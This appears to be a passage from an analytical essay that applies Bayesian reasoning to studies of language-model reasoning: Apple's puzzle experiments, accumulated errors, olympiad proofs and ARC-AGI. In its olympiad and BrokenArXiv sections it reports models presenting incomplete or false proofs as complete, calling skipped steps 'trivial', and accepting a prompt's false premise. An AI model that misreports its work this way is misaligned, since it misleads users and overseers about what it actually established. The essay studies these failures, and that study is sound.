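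The objection to River Crossing was more serious. Apple had used a three-person boat for all the larger puzzles, but six or more pairs cannot cross with a boat that size, so models had scored zero on puzzles with no solution. Failure on an impossible puzzle has a probability of 1 whatever we believe about the model's reasoning, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases in the revised paper, though they wrote only that the larger puzzles were "less suitable" because they need a bigger boat. They also pointed out that most models had already failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 moves.

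Lawsen also wrote that the models had been given zero for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible. But a model that calls a puzzle impossible may be wrong. When Khan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini solvable River Crossing puzzles without tools, it failed the one with five pairs and a three-person boat, and more than once declared a puzzle "logically impossible".

Critics also proposed letting models answer with a program. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi solution, and reported very high accuracy, although he admitted that he had run too few trials for a firm result. Shojaee and colleagues replied that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. They also said they wanted to study how a model works through a problem, as a teacher may ask for an integral by hand even though software could find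 it. They are right that the programs are weak evidence for the transfer claim, because the Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise.

But Apple's experiment with the supplied algorithm has the same weakness. If a model already knows the Hanoi algorithm, seeing it again should make no difference, whether or not the model can reason. Shojaee and colleagues answered this by also supplying an algorithm for the less familiar Checker Jumping, which did not help either. That algorithm, however, was a trial-and-error search that tries each possible move and goes back after a dead end. Following it by hand would take a model many more steps than the solution's 24 moves, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether models can carry out simple instructions.

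Khan and colleagues gave o4-mini and the older GPT-4o a Python interpreter and a River Crossing puzzle with twenty pairs and a boat that holds four. Both models began with a faulty plan. GPT-4o carried out its plan and gave a wrong answer, while o4-mini simulated its plan, found the mistake and switched to a method that worked. This is one comparison on one puzzle, and it addresses a different question from Apple's study, which tested models without tools.

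### A rebuttal that began as a joke

Lawsen's reply became the best-known rebuttal of the Apple study. Claude Opus wrote most of it, and Lawsen listed the model as first author until the preprint site's rules forced him to remove it. The Decoder, a news site about AI, later reported that he had intended the paper as a joke. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quoted Lawsen's admission that readers had missed what he meant as "obvious satire". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed the rebuttal as an "error-ridden joke".

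It did contain errors. An early version wrongly assumed that models rewrite the full list of moves at every step of their reasoning, which put the limit at about seven disks and seemed to explain the collapse. Lawsen corrected the calculation.

However, who wrote an argument matters only for the parts that readers have to take on trust. Anyone can count the tokens in a list of moves, or check that River Crossing has no solution with six pairs and a boat for three. There are at most 8,192 ways to place twelve people and a boat on two banks, and a short program can search them all. These points would hold even if Claude had written every word. Readers do have to trust Lawsen about the "very high accuracy" of the programs, because he gave neither the number of trials nor the scores. They should give that report little weight until someone repeats the test, which is easy to do. His claim that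 the models understood the solution and chose not to write it out is even harder to check, because a model that could not produce the moves might give the same explanation.

### Small errors over many moves

Khan and colleagues also pointed out that Apple had no baseline for accumulated errors. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes n moves without a mistake with probability pⁿ. The table applies this to the Hanoi puzzles for two assumed values of p.

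| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |

If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, however many moves it has already made, its chance of solving the puzzle still drops from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight. In 25 attempts at eight disks, it would succeed about twice on average and would have a 13% chance of never succeeding. A sharp collapse in scores can therefore happen without any change in how a model reasons.

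The results for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fit this calculation well. It solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which implies an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. At that rate it should solve about 3% of the nine-disk puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues report that its success rate collapses at nine disks.

Shojaee and colleagues are right that running out of output space can't explain a first wrong move around move 100 of 1,023, but a small error rate per move could. A model with 99% accuracy per move has an even chance of making its first mistake within 69 moves, no matter how long the puzzle is.

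But a constant error rate does not explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost every five-disk puzzle. If it solved 24 of 25, its accuracy was about 99.87% per move, and it should have solved about 71% of the eight-disk puzzles. Instead it failed, and if it made its first mistake around move 40 or 50, as the models typically did, its error rate per move was roughly ten times higher than with five disks. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, although the number of disks should not affect how far it gets if the error rate is constant.

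So larger puzzles seem to make each move less reliable, possibly because of the drop in effort. Accumulated errors alone would not explain why a model writes less as a puzzle gets longer. But if the model stops working out the moves, as Chan observed starting at nine disks, it will both write less and make more mistakes per move.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness caused the failures. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated, but at temperature zero it always picks the most probable token. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse at temperature zero and failed from eight disks on, so unlucky draws were not the cause. But a model can make mistakes without randomness when the most probable token is wrong. And because temperature zero produces nearly the same answer every time, 25 runs on one puzzle provide little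 more evidence than a single run.

The models also failed River Crossing with three pairs, often by the fourth move, and these failures are much harder to explain by accumulated errors. At 99% accuracy per move, a model should complete the 11 moves 90% of the time. If mistakes were independent, it would have to get almost one move in four wrong for its success rate to fall below 5%. The token limit doesn't explain the failures either, because the answer takes only about a hundred tokens. Shojaee and colleagues print part of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning about an even smaller puzzle, with two pairs. The model wrongly identifies a rule violation after two actors have crossed, although both agents are still on the other bank. A model that misapplies a rule has a different problem from one that loses its place in a long list.

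Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models see few large River Crossing puzzles in training. This would support the resemblance claim, but it is a doubtful explanation for failures with only three pairs. With three pairs and a boat for two, the puzzle has the same structure as the classic jealous husbands puzzle, which has been in print for centuries. The models may have failed to connect that puzzle with a version about actors and agents.

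### A replication with another model

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) at the Spanish National Research Council repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each setting ten times. To remove the problem of output length, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the model had reached. Gemini still failed consistently with about eight disks or more.

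This is good evidence that the model didn't fail for lack of room, but weaker evidence against accumulated errors, because the model still had to make 255 correct moves in total. A model with 99% accuracy per move would fail all ten trials at eight disks about 45% of the time. Starting from the middle of a puzzle may also be harder, since most published solutions start from the beginning.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then had two copies of the model take turns. This arrangement did worse and began to struggle at four disks. In most trials the copies made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal. This looks like a planning problem, because a slip would usually have produced an illegal move.

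The River Crossing tests used only puzzles that have a solution, and Gemini did very well. It easily solved the small puzzles with a boat for two, and with a boat for four it reliably moved 100 pairs across. The large puzzle doesn't require a search for a clever solution, because two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and these two moves repeat until everyone is over. But this takes 197 crossings, and with 99% accuracy per move, the model would have listed them all without a mistake only 14% of the time.

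Gemini could write almost 200 correct moves for River Crossing with a large boat, but failed on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that needed 255, even in short portions, so length cannot be the whole explanation. With the large boat, the River Crossing routine repeats every two moves, whereas the next move in Hanoi depends on where the disks are. The hardest River Crossing puzzle was much smaller, with five pairs and a boat that held three. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain that it has very few solutions and allows almost no deviation from them.

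### Duhem's problem

In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued that a physicist can never test a single hypothesis alone, because every prediction also depends on assumptions about instruments, conditions and other theories. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but logic cannot identify which. Similarly, predicting that a model with a general method will solve Hanoi with eight disks requires assuming that the model makes a real attempt, has enough room for its output and can write 255 moves without an error. Apple's critics said the model failed because such assumptions were false, while Apple blamed the model's reasoning.

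Jon Dorling showed in 1979 how Bayes's rule can divide the blame for a failed prediction between a theory and an assumption used with it. In one of his examples, the moon's motion seemed to be speeding up about twice as fast as Newton's theory predicted. The prediction assumed that tidal friction was too weak to matter. Dorling gave Newton's theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the assumption about tides 0.6. The observed value was impossible if both were true. He gave that value a probability of 0.05 if tidal friction mattered, whether or not Newton's theory was true, and 0.001 if Newton's theory was false and tidal friction did not matter.

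Three combinations remain, and each gets the product of its prior probability and the probability of the observation:

- Newton right, tides matter: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.018
- Newton wrong, tides matter: 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.002
- Newton wrong, tides do not matter: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.00006

Newton's theory accounts for 0.018 of the total of 0.02006, so its probability stays at about 0.9, while the probability of the assumption about tides falls from 0.6 to 0.003. The theory's probability barely changes because it was more credible than the assumption beforehand, and because no rival theory made the observed value likely without tidal effects.

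Michael Strevens, in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), worked out a general rule for a simpler case, in which the evidence affects a theory only by showing that the theory and an auxiliary assumption cannot both be true. Let h be the prior probability of the theory and a that of the assumption, and suppose that they are independent. The evidence removes the combination in which both are true, which had probability ha, and leaves 1 − ha. The theory is true and the assumption false in h(1 − a) of what remains, so the new probability of the theory is:

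h(1 − a) / (1 − ha)

The theory and the assumption therefore lose probability in the ratio (1 − h) to (1 − a). Whichever one a person doubted more before the test loses more probability after it.

Suppose a believer has a credence of 0.9 in the transfer claim but only 0.5 in the assumption that the puzzle allows a fair test. If the failure rules out the combination of the two, the credence in transfer falls to 0.82 and the credence in the test to 0.09. A sceptic who starts with 0.3 for transfer and 0.9 for the test ends with 0.04 and 0.86. (All four starting values are illustrative.)

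Researchers can also test such an assumption separately, for example by giving a model the 255 moves in scrambled notation and asking it to rewrite them in the required format. If it made a mistake every hundred moves, that would be evidence against the assumption about slips, regardless of one's views on reasoning.

### Dividing the blame for the collapse

The Apple results are more informative than a simple refutation because they show where the models failed and how much they wrote. There are three competing explanations for the failures. The models may have lacked a general method for the puzzle ("no method"). They may have had one but made occasional mistakes in carrying it out ("slips"). Or the test may have kept them from finishing, because they ran out of room or cut a long answer short ("test limits").

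The table gives each explanation a starting credence of one third and lists the probability of each of four results under each explanation. All the numbers are illustrative. The calculation assumes that the results are independent once the explanation is fixed, and that the stepwise result for Gemini would hold for the models Apple tested.

| Result | No method | Slips | Test limits |
|---|---|---|---|
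| First wrong Hanoi move after 40 to 100 correct ones | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Less reasoning near the point of collapse | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Hanoi in small portions still fails at eight disks | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Credence after the three results above** | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| River Crossing fails with three pairs | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Credence if one explanation covers everything** | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

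The Hanoi results attracted most of the attention, but on these numbers they raise the credence in "no method" only from 0.33 to 0.35. A sceptic who relies on the Hanoi collapse alone therefore has a weak case. The early mistakes favour slips, the shorter reasoning favours test limits, and the failure in small portions counts against test limits.

The result depends mainly on how unlikely failure on the 11-move puzzle would be if slips were the cause. The 0.05 estimate may be too low, because each river move requires several checks. Raising it to 0.2 lowers the final credence in "no method" to 0.64. The calculation also assumes that the failures on the two puzzles have a common cause. A model could have a sound method for Hanoi and none for River Crossing, in which case the failure with three pairs would support "no method" only for River Crossing.

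Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a two-person boat, the size Apple used with three pairs, which is evidence against "no method". If that success has a probability of 0.5 under "no method" and 0.95 under the other two explanations, and the Hanoi rows stay the same, the credence in "no method" for Gemini is 0.22. The models in both studies date from the first half of 2025, so "reasoning models collapse" is too broad a summary even for that period. People who cite the River Crossing failure should name the models that failed.

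### Later work on long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, September 2025) separates two abilities that the Apple puzzles combine, planning (deciding what steps to take) and execution (carrying them out). Its experiment removed the need for planning. A model received a dictionary that gave each of many common words a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it received a word, looked up the number and added it to a running total.

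Nearly all the models tested got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, the largest Qwen3 model, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The models already had the plan and all the information they needed, so errors in execution alone can make accuracy collapse.

Sinha and colleagues also turned the formula for accumulated errors around. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is approximately:

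ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, this gives a task length of 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, allows a task ten times as long at the same success rate.

The formula assumes a constant error rate, but Sinha and colleagues found that the rate rises during a task. To find out why, they replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text did some harm. With more mistakes in the history, accuracy dropped further. Sinha and colleagues suspect this happens because another mistake is a likely continuation of a text full of mistakes. Earlier mistakes also reduced the accuracy of larger models, but not of models that reasoned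 before answering.

This last finding limits how much the experiment can explain about the Apple study, which mainly tested reasoning models. Earlier mistakes that raise a model's error rate also can't explain where its first mistake occurs. Sinha and colleagues still think the models in the Apple study failed at execution, since they followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong. That explanation is reasonable for Tower of Hanoi, but it doesn't fit River Crossing with three pairs, where the models went wrong almost at once.

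Shojaee and colleagues would not fully accept the distinction. They regard carrying out logical steps reliably as part of reasoning, and ask how a model that cannot do this could write complex programs. People who define reasoning this way can count every slip as a failure of reasoning. The transfer claim is narrower and is compatible with slips, just as a person can know long division and still get the thirtieth digit wrong.

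Reasoning let models complete many more steps in a single answer. DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly, failed at four steps of the adding task, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If GPT-5 completes 2,100 steps half the time, its average accuracy is about 99.97% per step. At that rate, it would solve eight-disk Hanoi 92% of the time and ten-disk Hanoi 71% of the time. A step of the adding task may be easier than a Hanoi move, so these percentages are predictions that need testing.

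None of these experiments included a model from 2026. It would be unsurprising under either claim if such a model solved Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. A better test would be a disguised River Crossing puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three, solved without tools. The solution is short, so a failure would be hard to attribute to output limits or accumulated errors. The puzzle also has few solutions, so a model that follows a familiar routine is unlikely to find one by luck.

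## Olympiad proofs and how long a failure counts as evidence

Developers have replaced the models that failed Apple's puzzles, so anyone who cites those failures today has to decide how far they apply to current models. Mathematics competitions make this question easier to study because they set new problems every year.

By early 2025, reasoning models matched top human competitors on contests such as AIME, where every answer is a number. But a model can reach the right number by guessing a pattern or using faulty logic. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested whether models could write complete proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest that high-school students qualify for through AIME and other exams. The team ran the first models within hours of the problems' release, before solutions could enter any training data.

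Eleven reasoning models attempted each problem four times. Each of the four graders had been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two graders independently marked each solution out of 7, for a maximum of 42 across the six problems. USAMO publishes no marking scheme, so the graders wrote one based on solutions they had checked. They did not know which model had written each proof, but anonymity was incomplete for five models added later, including the four best.

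The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 12.6 points (30%), Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, OpenAI's o3 averaged 9.1, and its o4-mini averaged 8.0. None of the other seven models averaged more than 2 points, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks.

Human competitors usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always presented their work as a finished proof. The exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it had no rigorous solution. The models skipped crucial steps, calling them "trivial", and assumed that patterns in small cases held in general. Petrov and colleagues attributed some of the mistakes to training that rewards a boxed final answer. On one problem, Alibaba's model QwQ correctly found that all even numbers met the conditions, then gave only the number 2 as its boxed answer.

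Petrov and colleagues concluded that current models were severely limited in rigorous reasoning, and that overcoming this would take substantial advances. They also suggested that existing training methods might not be enough for work that needs logical precision.

### Three claims from one set of scores

The scores could support the claim that the eleven models could not write olympiad proofs, that language models trained to reason in text never will, or that no such model will within a year. The table divides the possibilities into cases that don't overlap. All its numbers are illustrative.

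| Possibility in March 2025 | Credence before the study | Probability of such poor scores | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| These models can already write such proofs | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| They cannot, but similar models will within a year | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.39 |
| Similar models will, but only later | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Models of this kind never will | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.30 |

If the eleven models lacked the ability to write such proofs, the poor scores had an average probability of 0.86, weighted by the starting credences, compared with 0.03 if they had it. The likelihood ratio is about 29, which raises the credence that they lacked the ability from 0.7 to 0.99.

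For the claim about the kind, the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.54, or 1.7, which raises the credence from 0.2 to 0.30. For the claim about the coming year, it is 0.9 divided by 0.415, or 2.2, which raises the credence from 0.4 to 0.59. These modest increases come mostly from ruling out that the models already had the ability. For someone who never believed they did, both ratios are about 1.1, because a model that will succeed next year usually fails this year.

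Failures by eleven models are not much stronger evidence about this kind of model than a failure by one, because they may not be independent. All eleven may have failed because developers had rewarded final answers rather than proofs. If so, testing more models trained the same way would reveal little about models trained differently.

### The gold-level results of July 2025

Four months later, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the IMO. Each scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad*. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in a message reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison that IMO coordinators had officially graded and certified its result. OpenAI reportedly had not entered, and had three former IMO medallists grade its proofs.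 AFP (2025) reported that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped. The official grade therefore confirms that DeepMind's proofs were correct, but we have only the companies' accounts of the conditions under which the models wrote their proofs.

Publicly available models did much worse on the same problems. The best scored slightly less than 40% in *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project by the group behind the USAMO study. The blog post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* notes that people were treating these results as proof of AI's weakness one day before the news of the gold-level scores. They were right about the models they could use, but should not have extended the result to models they had not seen. A similar gap appeared in research mathematics in February 2026, when companies' internal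 systems far outperformed their public models in a pilot test described in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

When a model seems unable to solve a problem, the failure may depend on the harness, the series of steps it is run through. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, reported that the public Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five of the six IMO problems when they ran it through a harness they had designed. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) warned that nobody had independently verified this. The MathArena tests had also used a harness, in which a model wrote 32 solutions and picked one by comparing them in a knockout tournament. So the tests showed what the models could do with that much help, and a more elaborate harness might produce better results.

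Epoch AI also argued that the gold-level results revealed little new ability. It used a difficulty scale by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on which the five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one 50. Google had already announced in May that Gemini Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30. In 2024, Google's AlphaProof had solved an IMO problem rated 40, but Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* explains that people first had to translate that year's problems into formal mathematical language. Epoch AI considered reliability the real advance in 2025, because each model had a single submission and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

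This correction is fair and also affects how people should have read the USAMO scores in March. Epoch AI's reviewer wrote at the time that models such as o3-mini, which averaged 0.9 points, seemed to have much of what they needed to solve many of the problems. Readers cannot tell from a total score whether a model was far from a proof or needed only one repair. Those who looked at the attempted proofs had reason to raise their credence that a model would succeed within a year, even though the scores alone were slight evidence against it.

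### Full marks in 2026

On the 2026 USAMO, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% and its successor GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena project. Language models graded the proofs first, and people then reviewed every solution. The human review left GPT-5.4's score unchanged and changed two other models' scores by 0.6 points each. A year earlier, some automatic graders had greatly inflated scores, in one case by a factor of about 22. GPT-5.5 came out in April, after the March contest, so its training data could have included some solutions.

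*Beyond Benchmarks* puts the best score of any model released before the 2025 USAMO at just below 5%, but Petrov and colleagues count Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25%, among those models. Even from 25%, the best score rose by about 70 points in a year. Not every leading model improved that much. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 only 47.0%, so even in 2026 one model's success was not reliable evidence that others would do as well.

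Competition officials graded some of the later results. On the 2025 Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates, a DeepSeek model with an elaborate harness scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human participants. The official jury graded its proofs knowing that a language model had written them.

The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores at the July 2026 IMO. Only seven of 666 human contestants achieved one, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) shows that the gold medal boundary was 29 points, compared with 35 the year before. Five of the six members of the British team scored no more than 1 point on either the third or the sixth problem. The 2026 paper therefore seems to have contained the kind of hard problems that Epoch AI had found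 lacking in 2025.

Xiaohongshu said that it had submitted its solutions to the IMO organisers for grading and that its rules allowed no human intervention. *Premieră mondială* (2026), an article in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, reported that both companies' results went through the official process. Deedy Das, an investor, reported perfect scores for four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Jurnalul, AI agents based on Claude graded those four models, so their scores deserve less weight until people have checked the proofs.

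These results refute the claim that no model would write such proofs within a year. They also refute the claim that language models trained to reason could never write them, unless that claim covers only models trained solely with rewards for final answers. The narrower claim may be true, but it is about a training method that developers were free to change.

### How a failure loses weight

The 2025 scores remain excellent evidence about the eleven models, but they become weaker evidence about current models with each new generation. Suppose each generation has a 0.5 chance of gaining an ability that the previous one lacked. If the study left someone with credence 0.99 that models could not write olympiad proofs, and they heard nothing more, their credence should fall to 0.49 after one new generation, 0.25 after two and 0.12 after three. Someone who had never heard of the study and started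 at 0.7 would reach 0.09 after three, so by then knowing about the study makes little difference.

A new failure on a similar test would restore most of the lost credence. It would also suggest that 0.5 was too high, since an obstacle is probably harder to remove if it has survived several generations than if it has faced only one.

New training methods are one reason to expect a failure to disappear. Petrov and colleagues named a likely cause of some mistakes, which gave developers something to fix. In a comment on *GDM also claims IMO gold medal* (Halberstadt, 2025), Vladimir Nesov predicted that systems able to write good proofs would supply training data for ordinary reasoning models within months.

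A famous failure should also lose weight faster than an obscure one, because it gives developers a target and gives a company that overcomes it something to advertise. *Beyond Benchmarks* lists model reports and release materials from Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and DeepSeek that use MathArena's results. However, a later success on a famous test is also weaker evidence for the transfer claim, for the reason Fodor gave about benchmarks that developers use as targets.

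### Failures that last

It would be equally wrong to assume that every failure will soon disappear. The best models scored about 5% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, when it appeared in 2021, and over 90% by 2024. But histories of AI tend to report the tests that models eventually passed. Suppose that researchers document 20 failures, and 12 disappear within two years. Someone who hears only about those 12 will think that all failures disappear that quickly, when only 60% did. And if someone answers each failure with "wait for the next model" but never names a date, no result can count against their claim.

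Models kept claiming proofs they didn't have even after finding proofs had stopped being difficult for them. MathArena tests for this with BrokenArXiv, a set of 87 statements based on the abstracts of research papers published between February and April 2026. The team altered each statement so that it was false if the paper was right, for example by reversing an implication, and asked models to prove it. A model passed if it recognised that the statement was false or admitted that it could not prove it. A language model judged the answers, a fairly easy task because it only had to check whether each answer attempted a proof.

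GPT-5.4, which had scored 95.2% on the USAMO, passed only 37.7% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed 16.2% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 4.5%.

The comparison with 2025 is imperfect because the olympiad problems asked for proofs of true statements, whereas BrokenArXiv also tests whether a model will contradict its user. Some of these failures may come from models accepting whatever a prompt assumes. Still, a solver that checks each step should notice when an argument does not work, so the failures are some evidence against the transfer claim for those models. If we assume such scores have a probability of 0.5 under the transfer claim and 0.8 under the resemblance claim, the likelihood ratio is about 0.6.

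This failure should also be recorded with a date, because newer models may fail less often. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time, 34 percentage points more than GPT-5.4. In 2025, an OpenAI researcher said that the company's experimental model knew it didn't have the right answer to the sixth IMO problem, and Epoch AI considered the claim plausible. MathArena updates its research benchmarks every month, so anyone who expects the failure to persist or disappear can predict a score for a specific date.

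## ARC-AGI and the charge of moving the goalposts

When models pass a test, researchers often replace it with a harder one, and people impressed by the result complain that the goalposts have moved. A goalpost shift is a change in what counts as evidence for a claim after a model meets or misses the old criterion. Such a change can be an excuse or a correction. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that reached its third version in March 2026, is a good case for telling the two apart because its creator said publicly what success would show before any model succeeded.

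### The puzzles and what a pass was meant to show

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, introduced the puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each one shows about three pairs of coloured grids on average, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a diagonal line that bounces off an obstacle. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second one exactly, including its size. Chollet wrote 1,000 of these puzzles, kept 200 of them private, and tried to give each its own rule. Solving them takes only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

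Chollet designed the test around his definition of intelligence, which is how efficiently a system learns new skills. He thinks that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would then be a system that can learn anything a person can, as efficiently as a person.

In 2019 François Chollet proposed that a program with human-level scores on ARC could learn from a handful of demonstrations to do a wide range of tasks that normally require human-like intelligence. He called this highly speculative. Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, had hoped that progress in computer chess would carry over to other abilities, and Chollet wrote that his own hope might fail as Newell's had if ARC turned out to have unintelligent shortcuts.

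Chollet was more specific in June 2024. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a language model that scored 80% within a year would put the field on track for AGI. "Quite possibly, yes," Chollet answered, but he wanted a model that had not been trained to anticipate the test. He said somebody could generate millions of similar puzzles, and enough of them would overlap with the private ones for a model trained on them to score highly from memory. A language model trained that way had already reached 35%. He added that even a solution without such training would probably be a huge milestone but not AGI in itself.

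In the same interview he listed flaws in the test. Some puzzles repeated each other, and some resembled things already online. He planned to release a second version later that year.

### From o3 to the second version

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports a best score of 55.5% in that year's competition. The target was 85%. On 20 December, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, announced that a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power, at about $4,560 per puzzle (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). GPT-4o had scored 5%.

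It is hard to say whether o3 met Chollet's condition. OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training puzzles, which would be about 300. That is far fewer than millions of generated puzzles, but OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training.

Chollet treated the result as a real pass anyway. He wrote in the announcement that o3 could adapt to tasks that were new to it, that earlier GPT models had lacked this ability, and that people would have to update their intuitions about AI. He also wrote that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He expected it to score under 30% on the second version of the benchmark.

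That version appeared in March 2025. It had the same format, but its puzzles needed more steps and took people an average of about 300 seconds each instead of 30. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports a score of 3.0% for o3. The earlier score of 87.5% came from the o3 preview, which OpenAI had confirmed was a different model from the o3 it released, so the two scores do not compare one model on two tests.

Scores then climbed quickly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, records 24.03% for the winner of the 2025 competition, 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% for a system by the company Poetiq that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly improve its answers. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% on the second version and 97.5% on the first, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

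ARC Prize suspects that training on similar puzzles accounts for part of this rise. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle, named the colours that ARC assigns to each number, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This shows that the model had seen ARC data. But the public puzzles have been on the internet since 2019, so a model might know the colours without having practised on millions of generated puzzles. If a model would know the colours with probability 0.95 after heavy practice and 0.8 without it (both figures are illustrative), the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2.

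### Games without instructions

For the third version, ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with small computer games. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games played on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of the controls, the rules or the goal. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them.

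The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a person finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is:

(h / a)²

The score for each level is the ratio of the person's action count to the model's, squared. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. A model can earn a small bonus for beating the person, and later levels count for more. Squaring exaggerates improvement near the top of the scale. A model that cuts its actions from four times the person's number to the same number rises from about 6% to 100%, even though it could already finish the level.

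ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two out of ten members of the public finished each game, though many others did not. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the human baseline was at first the second-best player out of ten. By April, ARC Prize had lowered it to roughly the middle player among those who finished the level. This changed the criterion after the first results and made the test easier for models. Every model scored below 1% under both rules, so the change made little difference at the time. The highest score in the April paper is 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6.

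By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on the same day. Those still appeared to be the highest scores in early October.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" and cites the 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the results a step change in what leading models can do, but does not claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch that a saturated benchmark would not prove AGI. It points out that the games are small, their rules never vary at random, and each has a fixed goal, unlike most of what people deal with outside a test.

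### One model, two scores

Astra has two scores because it was tested in two harnesses that handle memory differently. In the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses a long conversation instead of dropping the oldest part. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it answers.

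| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

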